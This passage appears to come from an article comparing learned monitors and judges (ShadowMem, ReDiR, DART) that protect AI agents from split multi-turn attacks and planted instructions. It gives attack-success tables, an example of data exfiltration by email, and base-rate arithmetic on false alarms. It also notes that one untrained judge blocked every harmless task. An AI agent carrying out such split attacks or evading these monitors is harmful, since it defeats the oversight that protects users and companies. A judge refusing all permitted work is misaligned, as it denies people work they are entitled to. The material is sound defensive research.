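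To reduce that risk, the researchers trained the model on 206 attacks and 70 harmless tasks. It earned a reward for each correct verdict, and its notes earned credit for later correct verdicts too. The test attacks were chains of tool calls that each looked harmless:

| Judge | What it reads | Trained for this? | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Extra tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
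| none | – | – | 100% | 100% | – |
| Qwen3-4B | full history | no | 62.5% | 79.2% | 12,900 |
| GPT-5-mini | full history | no | 37.5% | 50.0% | 12,700 |
| Qwen3-4B | full history | yes | 16.7% | 77.8% | 12,900 |
| Qwen3-4B | notes | no | 0% | 0% | 7,300 |
| Qwen3-4B | notes | yes | 8.3% | 94.4% | 7,000 |

Without training, the judge with notes scored perfectly against attacks only because it rejected every task. The trained version was better than the full-history judges on both measures and read about half as much. But only 18 harmless tasks were left for testing after training, and the 94.4% means that 17 of them went through.

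In one example, an agent searches for a confidential strategy document, looks up a contact at another company, and tries to email the document there. ShadowMem's judge approved the first two steps and rejected the email. The two-state automaton for confidential files would have done the same with almost no computation. The judge is more useful when nobody has marked the document as confidential in a form that a gate can check.

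ShadowMem's alarms came 0.06 turns before the harmful action on average, but that average includes some that came too late to stop it.

### Using the evidence to choose the next action

*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, August 2026) describes ReDiR, a method that looks for risk before the agent proposes each action. A lightly modified copy of the agent's own model reads the run so far and compresses the evidence of risk into eight lists of numbers. The software adds these lists to the input of the unmodified model, which then chooses the next action.

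The training relies on models often refusing a harmful task when they see it whole. The researchers split harmful tasks over several turns and also showed the model each task in one piece. When the model safely ended the one-piece version, they used that response as the training target for the split version. They also trained on harmless runs to keep the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged.

All the defences in the comparison learned from the same 55 file-handling tasks. Dai and colleagues refer to ShadowMem by another name, MAGE. These are the shares of attacks in MT-AgentRisk that achieved their harmful goal:

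| Agent's model | No defence | ShadowMem | ReDiR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.2% | 29.4% | 5.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 48.2% | 20.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 65.8% | 34.2% | 7.9% |

ReDiR also kept the attack success rate below 7% on eight kinds of tools absent from its training. ShadowMem let through far more attacks here than the 8.3% in its own paper. The models and attacks differed, but the gap is a reason not to assume that a learned monitor will do equally well on new work.

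The results were reversed for planted instructions. On AgentDojo with Qwen3.5-9B, ShadowMem reduced the attack success rate from 20.7% to 1.2%, while ReDiR reduced it only to 13.1%. But ShadowMem also reduced ordinary task completion from 83.5% to 69.1%, while completion with ReDiR was 88.7%.

ReDiR and DART both need access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model can't add either one. ReDiR makes harmful proposals less likely but doesn't check the proposals the agent makes, so it can reduce the number of harmful proposals a gate has to block but can't replace the gate.

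### How many alarms are correct

Half the runs in DART's tests were harmful. Harmful runs are much rarer in normal use, so a larger share of alarms would be false. Suppose 1 run in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor detects 99% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million runs, 100 are harmful. The monitor flags 99 of those and 9,999 harmless runs, so only about 1 in 100 of its alarms is correct.

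In general, if *b* is the share of runs that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of correct alarms is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

With *b* still at 1 in 10,000, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the last few points of detection:

| Detection | False alarms | Harmful runs caught, per million runs | Harmless runs flagged, per million runs | Correct alarms |
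|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 100% | 12% | 100 | 119,988 | 0.08% |

The last row uses DART's average rates on split tasks. DART raised no false alarms on ASEval, but 40 harmless runs per model are too few to establish a low rate. A monitor that wrongly flags 7% of harmless runs would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 40. A developer would need about 30,000 harmless runs without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

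It also matters whether an error rate applies to a run or a step. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one step in about 40% of harmless 50-step runs.

A second check can remove many false alarms. If another monitor with the same error rates examined the 10,098 flagged runs, and its errors were independent of the first monitor's, it would flag 98 harmful runs and 100 harmless ones, so about half of the remaining alarms would be correct. But two language models are likely to misjudge some of the same runs, so the improvement would be smaller.

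Harmful runs are more common in some settings than in others. If an agent encounters a planted instruction in 1 run in 100, perhaps because it reads messages from strangers, half of the original monitor's alarms are correct without a second check. A monitor is therefore more useful to a company where attacks are likely.

### Certainty and coverage

Within its model, a written rule's verdict on the harms it names is certain, however often attacks occur. A learned monitor may also catch harms that nobody listed, but its error rates are estimated from a sample of runs. DART's threshold was set to flag 10% of harmless runs, but on three of the six models it flagged 17% or more of new harmless runs. New tools, a new model or a new kind of attack can change the rates again, and the score for a single run doesn't show whether the monitor misjudged that run.

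A company can combine the two by treating the monitor's alarm as an event in the gate's model. If *m* is an alarm and *x* an irreversible action, the rule

*x* → (approved or not once *m*)

requires a person's approval for every irreversible action after an alarm. The gate enforces this rule with certainty, although the alarm itself remains uncertain. If the monitor misses an attack, the gate's other rules still apply. A false alarm costs an approval request instead of the whole run. The gate must also wait for the monitor's verdict before each irreversible action, so a slow judge delays harmless work too.
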